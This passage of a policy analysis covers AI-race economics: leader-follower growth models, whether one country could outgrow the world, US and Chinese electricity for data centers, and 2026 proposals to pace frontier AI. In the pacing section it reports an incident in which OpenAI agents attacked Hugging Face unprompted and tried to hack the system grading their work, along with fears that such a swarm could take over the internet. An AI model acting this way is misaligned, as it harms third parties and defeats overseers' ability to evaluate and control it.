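The range for β is also generous. At its midpoint of 0.5, a leader with twice the follower's deployment would improve its technology relative to the follower's by 41 percent a year from experience alone. Even at 0.2, which Sytsma describes as weak, it would gain 15 percent a year. Evidence from web search gives little support for gains this large, although coding agents may improve more from use than search engines do. Sytsma chose the range because there was no good evidence for a narrower one.

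In the runs where the gap widened without reaching 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Sytsma classes these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap would keep growing if nothing changed. But a follower with about three-quarters of the leader's income could still invest, find allies or change its policies, so "decisive" seems too strong for most of these runs.

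### Whether catch-up grows with the gap

If λx stays constant and positive, the model eventually gives impossible results. Suppose the leader's technology starts 1.65 times as good as the follower's and λx is 0.5. Even ignoring the other loops, the leader's technology would be about 440 times as good as the follower's after five years and 10^32 times as good after ten.

Ord (2026) analyzes this kind of growth in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A quantity that grows in proportion to its size times the logarithm of its size grows doubly exponentially, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. This is faster than any ordinary exponential, but the quantity remains finite at every date. The ratio between leader and follower grows this way when λx is positive. Ord thinks that faster-than-exponential AI progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten each round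 of improvement.

Catch-up that strengthened with the gap could also stop the lead from running away. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, show that the result depends on exactly how catch-up works. In an older model by Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps,

follower's growth = own innovation + *c* × (leader ÷ follower − 1)

where *c* is the follower's ability to adopt the leader's technology. Catch-up keeps getting stronger as the follower falls behind, so the gap always stays finite. In the alternative,

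follower's growth = own innovation + *c* × (1 − follower ÷ leader)

catch-up can never add more than *c*, perhaps because very advanced technology is hard for a distant follower to use. Suppose that the leader's innovation raises its productivity by 10 percent a year and the follower's own innovation raises its productivity by 2 percent. The table gives the lead that each formula eventually produces.

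| Value of *c* | Catch-up keeps strengthening | Catch-up levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 times ahead | Grows without limit |
| 10% | 1.8 times ahead | 5 times ahead |

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two formulas on the productivity of 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, treating schooling as the source of a country's ability to catch up. The version in which catch-up levels off fit the data better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

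So being far behind doesn't guarantee that a follower will catch up. But the countries that fell further behind had extremely little schooling, and by 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were below the updated threshold. China is very different from these countries. In AI, a severe shortage of chips might have a similar effect by leaving a follower unable to use methods it already understands. Even then, the gap in this example would grow at an ordinary exponential rate, far more slowly than in Sytsma's runs with a high λx.

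### Intervening early or late

Sytsma also tests whether the follower can prevent a 100-fold gap if it acts once the leader is five times richer. One policy, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research, makes hardware shortages more damaging and reduces reinvestment. The other, "ecosystem containment", restricts where the leader can sell its AI, for example through procurement rules and technical standards. This limits how much the leader deploys its AI and learns from doing so. Sytsma tests each policy at three strengths.

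| Share of 100-fold gaps prevented | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology, denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Self-reinforcing technology, containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Other runs, denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Other runs, containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not.

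Acting sooner helped most against self-reinforcing technology. In runs with that technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps when it began early and 12 percent when it began at the five-fold point. Sytsma concludes that weaker action taken early works better than strong action taken later. The runs without self-reinforcing technology, of which there were only about 80, don't fit that conclusion well. In those runs, strong denial prevented 93 percent of the 100-fold gaps even when it began at the five-fold point, and starting earlier made little difference.

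Policies did poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because Sytsma assumed they could do little to weaken it. Strong denial lowered λx by only 0.06, while λx could be as high as 0.50, so in most cases technology kept reinforcing itself. A policy that stopped the leader from automating its research would work much better in the model, but the follower would find it very hard to impose one.

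The two policies also don't match the current rivalry very well, because the follower restricts the leader in the model, whereas American export controls restrict the follower. The simulations therefore don't show how well those controls work. In the model, the controls would appear mainly as a larger or longer-lasting hardware gap.

The argument for acting early also depends on knowing which loop is operating. Sytsma recommends measuring how fast deployment is growing, how much income goes into hardware and how much AI improves through use. Governments could then watch for changes in these feedbacks instead of relying on benchmark scores, and prepare responses in advance. Waiting for certainty could leave the follower too little time, but treating every temporary lead as decisive would waste resources.

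### Replacing people, and trading with other countries

Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can, so a country in the model can keep adding AI workers without running short of people to work with them. He counts each AI agent as equivalent to between 1 and 16 people. The upper figure is for an agent that works nonstop, or about four times the hours of someone with a 40-hour week, and is four times as efficient.

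In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that the gap can still widen without limit. The loops that run through deployment are weaker while people remain important, because extra AI adds less to output, but they approach their original strength as AI becomes a larger part of the workforce. This result requires AI to be a reasonably good substitute for people. If every extra unit of output also needed some human work that AI couldn't do, such as physical care or legally required approval, additional AI would eventually add almost nothing. Better technology could still make those people more productive, but deploying more AI wouldn't produce a 100-fold gap by itself.

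The two economies also don't trade goods or services. With trade, a follower could buy the leader's AI, learn from imported products, or earn money by supplying parts and raw materials that the leader needs. The leader would gain too, so including trade wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap. The model leaves out third countries as well, although a follower with rich trading partners is in a much better position than one on its own.

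### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Trade is also central to a related argument in Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work. A country with AGI can invest its output in more AI workers and robots, which produce more output. He thinks growth would then keep accelerating, although most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

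If two countries both grow at 3 percent a year, the ratio between them stays constant. But in Davidson's example, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output:

output after *t* years = *Y* ÷ (1 − *kYt*)

where *Y* is its starting output and *k* is a constant unrelated to the *k* used earlier for leads. Suppose that country A starts with an output of 2 and grows at 10 percent a year, while country B starts with 1 and grows at 5 percent. After five years A is 3 times as large as B, and after nine years it is 11 times as large. Yet B stays exactly ten years behind A the whole time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly notes that a small lead becomes proportionally larger when everyone follows the same accelerating path.

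In Sytsma's model, the gap itself makes the leader grow faster relative to the follower, whereas in Davidson's example each country's growth depends only on its own size. A follower in Davidson's example could still become economically insignificant, even if it made no mistakes and the number of months it lagged by never grew.

When countries trade, the size of the whole trading group matters. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with one another and had the same AI, their combined economy would be three times as large as America's and would outgrow it. So Davidson concludes that a country, or a group of allies, needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. He thinks leading in AI could push the United States past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and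 he estimates that a similar rise would take America's share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The leader would also need goods that only other countries can make, such as ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips. Davidson thinks cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if output then doubled every few months, the leader could recover quickly. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms.

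Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that other countries would catch up. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American AI system might direct German workers building advanced robots in a German factory. Germany would then have the robots and could tax the factory's income, even if an American company took much of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made American companies richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a group of allies extending the existing chip controls is more likely to attempt this than the United States alone, unless a small group had seized power there.

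In the LessWrong discussion *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that no such effort would be necessary, since copying wouldn't speed up along with research and each product would be obsolete by the time others copied it. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention. Their disagreement is largely about how good the followers' AI would be. Davidson accepted that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who also thought four times as fast and were much smarter. But once software progress slowed, followers could get AI that was about as good. Whether they would still have time to catch up depends on how quickly the leader could build factories and robots in the meantime.

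That timing is even tighter for a single company. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that somehow acquired $1 trillion of it would have to double its holdings every month for nine months to overtake everyone else. He originally expected doubling to take about a year just after AGI. He later decided monthly doubling was more plausible if it began after a software explosion, when the company's AI would be much better, but he still thinks a company probably wouldn't manage it.

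A temporary economic lead might last longer if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so whoever could collect the rest would have an enormous advantage. Davidson says it is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of those resources. But a country with 90 percent of output could make its share permanent by claiming 90 percent of the resources, even if others later matched its technology.

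Even a 100-fold income gap wouldn't necessarily give the leader power over the follower. In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the US economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson admitted he had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic advantage would probably produce technology that could disable a rival's nuclear forces. That is possible, but it requires a separate military breakthrough that neither his growth argument nor Sytsma's model includes.

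## Electricity for data centers

Power plants take years to build and then run for decades, so anyone planning electricity supply for AI has to guess how long an early lead will matter. China is adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, and some American executives have warned that this could decide who leads in AI.

### The two power systems

A gigawatt (GW) measures how fast a plant can supply electricity, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of electricity. A 1 GW plant running all year produces 8.76 TWh. The first three rows below come from the International Energy Agency's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*. The others are projections by the research firm BloombergNEF, from Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026).

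| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in electricity demand, 2025 | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Expected yearly growth, 2026 to 2030 | Close to 2% | 4.9% |
| Extra yearly demand by 2030 | 420 TWh | 2,600 TWh |
| New generating capacity over five years | About 600 GW | More than 3,400 GW |
| Data centers' share of demand growth, 2024 to 2030 | 38% | 6% |
| Data centers' share of all demand in 2030 | Almost 7% | 2% |

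China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. Much of this was solar and wind, which run for fewer hours than coal or gas plants, so capacity figures overstate how much electricity China can count on. Even so, Goldman Sachs analysts expect China's spare capacity in 2030 to be more than three times the world's data center demand.

Data centers add about 160 TWh of demand in each country if we apply their shares of growth, 38 percent in the United States and 6 percent in China, to the IEA's forecasts, which cover a slightly different period. The IEA itself expects data centers to account for about half of American growth, or 210 TWh. The Chinese share is small mainly because factories, electric cars and air conditioners are adding so much demand there.

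A consultant in Shanghai told Bloomberg that connecting a data center to the grid is "a non-issue in China". In the United States, some utilities tell data centers to expect to wait years for a connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that connecting a new power plant to the US grid took five years on average in 2023, up from less than two years between 2000 and 2007.

Speculative requests make the queues longer. In Texas, large users' requests to connect grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, well above the state's record demand of 85 GW. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) warns that developers will build only a limited and uncertain share of these projects.

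Electricity prices matter less than waiting times. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, at which a new AI data center would spend less than 5 percent of its revenue on electricity. If Chinese electricity were half that price, a similar data center there would save at most 2.5 percent of revenue. American wholesale electricity prices were about the same in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026), though they rose sharply in some regions.

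### Does power limit American AI now?

In January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that chipmakers would soon produce more chips than anyone outside China could turn on, perhaps within the year. Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution said that power, rather than chips, was limiting how fast American developers could move. Anthropic has complained that "lengthy, patchwork regulatory processes" hold up data centers, power plants and transmission lines for years. BloombergNEF thinks some American markets could be effectively short of electricity by 2030.

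In 2024, Epoch AI also expected power to be the first constraint on AI's growth. By December 2025, some of its researchers were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Ostrovsky (2026) says in the Epoch AI overview *What you need to know about AI energy use* that American supply will "probably" keep up with data centers. Electricity is cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can usually afford to pay extra for power. Musk's own company xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data center running in 122 days. American power generation has barely grown for decades, but neither has demand, so the lack of growth is weak evidence that generation can't grow.

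Stocks of memory fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' in late 2025, and prices rose roughly tenfold by early 2026. If power were the only shortage, unused chips and memory would be piling up instead. The IEA reports that makers of high-bandwidth memory can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. So chips are at least as scarce as power, and Musk's prediction looks premature.

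Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but has difficulty getting it to data centers. This delays particular sites more than it limits the country's total data center capacity. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so chips meant for a site without power can go to one that has it. The company that planned the delayed site loses far more than the country does.

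Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank ten countries by how valuable a data center would be there. The United States comes second, but an extra year's delay would drop it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, India and Canada. The ranking doesn't include China, which can't get enough chips to fill its own data centers. American delays could therefore push projects into friendly countries well before helping China.

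Plentiful power isn't enough without chips, as the Horinger campus shows. The IEA reports that senior Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against investing too much in data centers, and that developers have canceled many projects.

### Gas, batteries, flexible demand and nuclear power

Many American developers plan to generate their own electricity from gas instead of waiting for a grid connection. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants at data centers worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. That would cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in American data center capacity.

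On-site plants have two disadvantages. A data center that relies on them needs spare turbines in case some fail, so it has to build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it uses. Turbines are also scarce, and a new order can take around five years to arrive. By early 2026, developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects.

AI's demand for power also changes too fast for turbines to follow. One data center's demand rose from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, whereas a typical small turbine needs about five minutes to reach full output. Batteries can cover the difference. The IEA expects the capacity of longer-lasting batteries at data centers to grow from about 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 20–25 gigawatts in 2030.

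Flexible demand could free much more power than on-site gas. Utilities build enough plants to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, and many are idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky reports that if data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25 percent, at times when demand is highest, the grid would have room for 76 GW of them. This cut is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year.

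A 100-megawatt data center takes in nearly $200 million a month, so shutting down for 22 hours would cost it about $6 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs $178 million. A company should therefore be glad to promise to shut down for 22 hours every year in return for a connection three months sooner. Ostrovsky points out that companies would already be doing this if it were easy. Interrupting a training run is technically difficult, and customers expect a service that is always available.

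Nuclear power will take longer. By early 2026, data center operators had conditional agreements to buy 45 GW from small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These agreements help reactor companies raise money, but nobody has built the reactors yet. Technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025.

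### Federal rules and local votes

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for faster permits and a larger grid. Much of the work since then has fallen to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. In June 2026, it ordered regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large users. This was less than the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). But *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that one commissioner said FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to act.

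PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, had proposed cutting power to large users that had not arranged for matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and seemed discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying new power plants and large users together in a one-year review. Other operators proposed rules on flexible demand and on customers that bring their own power (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

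Other federal policies make the shortage worse. Solar and wind made up almost 90 percent of the generating capacity the United States added in the first eight months of 2024, according to S&P Global figures that the economist Paul Krugman cites. In *AI Is Power-Hungry*, Krugman accuses the Trump administration of trying to block such projects while promising to make the country dominant in AI.

Local opposition is growing too. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in ten states, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that they sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Epoch AI's argument that companies can pay more for power is weakest here, because a town may refuse a data center no matter how much a company offers.

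### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted extremely fast growth in AI and its electricity use. He thought electricity would probably be the biggest constraint on supply, and that American natural gas could overcome it.

| Year (approximate) | Power for the largest training cluster | All AI power compared with US electricity production |
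|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 GW | 5% |
| 2028 | 10 GW | 20% |
| 2030 | 100 GW | 100% |

His forecasts for 2026 were very good. He expected the largest cluster to have the computing power of about a million H100 chips, and Colossus 2 had the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million by late November.

AI data centers reached his total for that year early. They had about 30 GW of capacity worldwide in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* cites an estimate that American data centers of all kinds used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. That implies average American demand of about 460 GW. If the world's AI data centers run at three-quarters of their capacity on average, their power use equals about 5 percent of American demand.

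He underestimated spending. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, but the IEA reports that leading cloud companies alone planned $715 billion of capital spending, mostly on data centers.

Aschenbrenner's later forecasts look too high. They have the largest cluster's power growing tenfold every two years, which means doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI finds that the power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site would grow from 1 GW in late 2026 to 10 GW in 2029 and 100 GW in 2032. Ostrovsky thinks all American AI data centers together could need 100 GW by 2030, which is what Aschenbrenner forecast for one cluster. Gas could eventually supply that much, but the waits for turbines make it very unlikely by 2030.

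### Expensive power soon or cheap power later

Suppose a company can get 1 GW in two years at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, perhaps from on-site gas, or 1 GW in ten years at 7.5 cents, perhaps from a nuclear plant or a new transmission line. The prices are illustrative, though the lower one comes from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At these prices, the early power costs about $0.66 billion more per year.

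In their model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt data center $543 million over its life, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million. Paying double is therefore worthwhile if the power arrives about nine months sooner. For a 1-gigawatt data center, which is worth about $100 billion, doubling the price costs $4.4 billion. If each year of delay removes 5.5 percent of the remaining value, an eight-year delay costs $36 billion. This estimate is rough because the model's longest delay is 18 months.

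It also assumes that AI computing will stay as profitable as it is now. A 1 GW data center costs about $45 billion, based on the IEA's range of $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. If four-fifths of that pays for computing equipment that lasts four years, and the rest for buildings that last 15, the owner must recover $9.6 billion a year. The table excludes staff, maintenance, interest and taxes.

| Price of computing | Yearly revenue | Left after equipment and cheap power | Left after equipment and expensive power |
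|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | $24 billion | $13.7 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Half of today's | $12 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 40 percent of today's | $9.6 billion | −$0.7 billion | −$1.3 billion |

At today's price of computing, the cost of electricity hardly affects the choice. If that price halves, expensive power takes more than a third of the money that would otherwise be left. If it falls to 40 percent of today's level, the data center can't cover its costs even with cheap power. An owner who had already bought the chips would probably keep running them but wouldn't replace them, and the power plant could be idle within a few years.

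If leads reinforce themselves, the leading company can probably keep charging high prices, and getting electricity early also strengthens its lead. If 1 GW adds the same small amount to the log gap in the lead equation whenever it arrives, an amount added in year two will grow 2.2-fold by year ten with *k* at +0.10, but shrink to a third with *k* at −0.14.

Power that comes online later would probably add less to a lead. One gigawatt was about 3 percent of the world's AI power capacity in late 2025, but it will be at most 1 percent if American AI data centers reach 100 GW by 2030. In RAND's model, relieving a hardware shortage can also turn a stable gap into a widening one, which is another reason for the leader to hurry. But more electricity would have that effect only if the leader already had the chips to use it.

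If adoption matters most, the late project looks much better. Several companies would probably sell similar models at low prices, and a country would need cheap electricity for many data centers as well as for its factories and homes. The IEA's figures imply that a nuclear plant costs between $4,000 and $10,000 per kilowatt, or $4 billion to $10 billion for 1 GW. A plant that saved $0.66 billion a year for 40 years, starting ten years from now, would save $26 billion in total, which is worth about $7 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate.

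Cheaper electricity alone doesn't justify an eight-year wait while computing is so profitable, even if early leads fade. A power plant built after the wait is a good investment because it can serve any customer for decades. Building one early is a bet on high computing prices, and most of the money at risk is in the chips. Doubling the cost of turbines would reduce the value of a 100-megawatt project by $168 million, which suggests that turbines for 1 GW cost around $1.7 billion, compared with about $36 billion for the computing equipment.

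### Investments that make sense either way

Governments have reason to make it easier to connect to the grid whether or not an early lead in AI reinforces itself. About half of the expected growth in American electricity demand comes from outside data centers, so new transmission lines would be useful even if the AI boom ended. The same is true of factories that make large power transformers, which now take more than two years, and sometimes five, to be delivered in North America.

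Flexible demand is even safer, because it uses existing power plants. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, expects that customers who can reduce their demand will get power sooner. Batteries help customers do this and can also support the wider grid.

Governments can also prepare sites before anyone needs them, as France has done for large AI data centers. Permits and a grid connection cost little compared with chips, and they let a country build quickly if having electricity early proves valuable.

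On-site gas is riskier. It makes more sense if the data center will eventually join the grid and keep the turbines as backup, or if the owner can sell them. A gas plant in a remote place with one customer and no grid connection could become worthless if that customer leaves.

### Who pays

When a utility builds lines and plants for a data center that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for them. This is a serious risk because demand forecasts are uncertain. The Department of Energy found projections of extra data center demand by 2030 that ranged from 35 to 108 GW, according to the America First Policy Institute. In its 2025 assessment, the grid watchdog NERC raised its ten-year forecast of growth in North America's summer peak to 224 GW, 69 percent more than it had forecast a year earlier (Fortune, 2026).

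Lovins (2025) warns that speculation about AI could lead to at least $100 billion of unnecessary construction. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, but data centers used 4.4 percent in 2023. Today's forecasts have a better basis, since data centers already accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025.

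Regulators or utilities in 24 states have approved or proposed protections for customers other than data centers. These include deposits, fees for leaving early, and minimum payments for up to 20 years, whether or not the data center uses the power. The IEA thinks such measures protect utilities fairly well but is less sure that they protect households. Few states require data centers to cover the full cost, and Georgia's legislature abandoned a bill that would have stopped utilities from passing it on to consumers.

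Data centers don't always raise bills. If a region has spare capacity, a large new customer can help pay for the existing grid. Ostrovsky cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which states with more demand growth tended to have lower average prices. But wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers.

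Data centers built quickly also tend to run on gas power. A gas plant that supplies a constant 1 GW emits roughly 4 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. The IEA expects data centers' emissions to double to about 350 million tons in 2035, which would be about 2 percent of worldwide emissions from electricity. Local pollution can be a more immediate problem. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply near xAI's first large data center after the company installed gas turbines.

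### The race as an argument for subsidies

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that belief in a permanent lead drives hundreds of billions of dollars in spending and "a general willingness to treat AI development as a wartime mobilization". Many who call for more electricity would also profit from it. Anthropic needs it for its models, and Nvidia, whose CEO Jensen Huang warned about China's energy advantage, sells AI chips. But the IEA also documents the delays they describe.

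Even if leads reinforce themselves, companies may not need public money to build data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that companies should already be willing to pay twice as much for electricity if it lets them open a data center a year sooner. Yet at least 37 states offer data centers tax incentives, which the study values at $338 million for a typical 100-megawatt site, or about 3 percent of the site's value. These incentives may draw a data center from one state to another, but the country gains little if the company would have built it in the United States anyway.

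Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose subsidies for such a profitable industry. They suggest that governments instead offer faster approval to developers who agree to use clean energy, invest in the grid or pay more tax. A government can make that offer only if it can shorten the wait, which in the United States depends on grid operators, states and towns as well as the federal government.

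## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued both that an early lead in AI might last and that the companies in front should slow down. He made the first argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, the week after DeepSeek released R1. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that making it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, it and the United States would both have such AI, and China might put it to military use more effectively. If China couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while. He wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI.

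He called this only a possibility. But if he is right, selling China chips a year too early could be a permanent mistake, and so could slowing down. Neither of his scenarios has clearly happened. By late 2026 China had received the equivalent of about two million H100 chips, and its companies' models were several months behind.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Pacing means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible while continuing to deploy it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing.

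In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing frontier development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. This fits METR's estimate for Anthropic. The second was an incident that alarmed Amodei, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, without being asked. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

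He thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023, when others called for a pause, he saw little point in one, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal how a dangerous model might behave.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, provided they could verify compliance.

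Amodei kept his earlier view of leads. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he wrote that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing, and he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Chinese government's hostility is easy to understand, since Amodei wants China to cooperate while the United States denies it the means to catch up. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

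### What a six-week delay achieves

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much better model to develop the next one, which would directly slow the research loop. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait.

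Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training, mostly on text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

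The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay will barely change when dangerous AI arrives. The first three estimates below come from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), and the last comes from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
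| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 2 weeks until AI does all AI research; 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, for the same two milestones |
| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute, from January 2027 | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

The first three are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. That estimate is small because Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the delay and can use what they learn when training starts.

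If the estimate is roughly right, the delay reduces Anthropic's research lead very little and gives the industry very little extra time for safety research. It could still be worthwhile if it prevents theft of the new model's weights.

Some people doubted from the beginning that Anthropic wanted to slow down. In June, when the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The later delay is evidence against this, but only weak evidence if it sets progress back by a few days.

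### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

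OpenAI suggested tracking model capabilities with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

A shared limit would also shrink leads, because followers could keep improving until they reached it while the leader waited there for approval. A company would give up much more by agreeing if it expected its lead to reinforce itself than if it expected rivals to catch up anyway.

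### Can the United States afford to slow down?

Parrack thinks the United States can slow frontier development, because its main advantage over China is its 9-to-1 lead in compute rather than its few months' lead in research. If American and Chinese models were equally good, a leading American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

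Parrack applies the same reasoning to the United States as a whole. If China put half its compute into research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI. If four American labs each matched it, the ratio would still be 14 to 1.

Parrack also argues that going more slowly might not delay the United States overall, since accidents cause delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. OpenAI still caught up with Anthropic in November, so a company can remain among the leaders after a delay of that length. It is less clear that a slower pace would have prevented the setbacks.

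Security is another reason to take more time. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the best models or the methods behind them, and thinks AI companies would probably need government help to prevent such theft.

One objection is that China might pool its compute while American companies keep competing with one another. This would make China's largest project much bigger, but any American lab with more than a ninth of American AI compute would still have more compute than all of China. Pooling would matter more if pacing rules held every American lab far below its full capacity and the government could not relax those rules quickly.

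Export controls might also fail during an American slowdown. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a future in which Washington bargains over its controls and one in which it enforces them strictly, and calls a middle path more likely than either. Equal access to new chips could cut the American compute advantage to about 1.5 to 1 within eighteen months. Matching China's research would then take two-thirds of the compute the United States could put into research, leaving much less for safety. This is a serious problem for Parrack's argument, which depends on a compute lead that American policy partly created and could undo.

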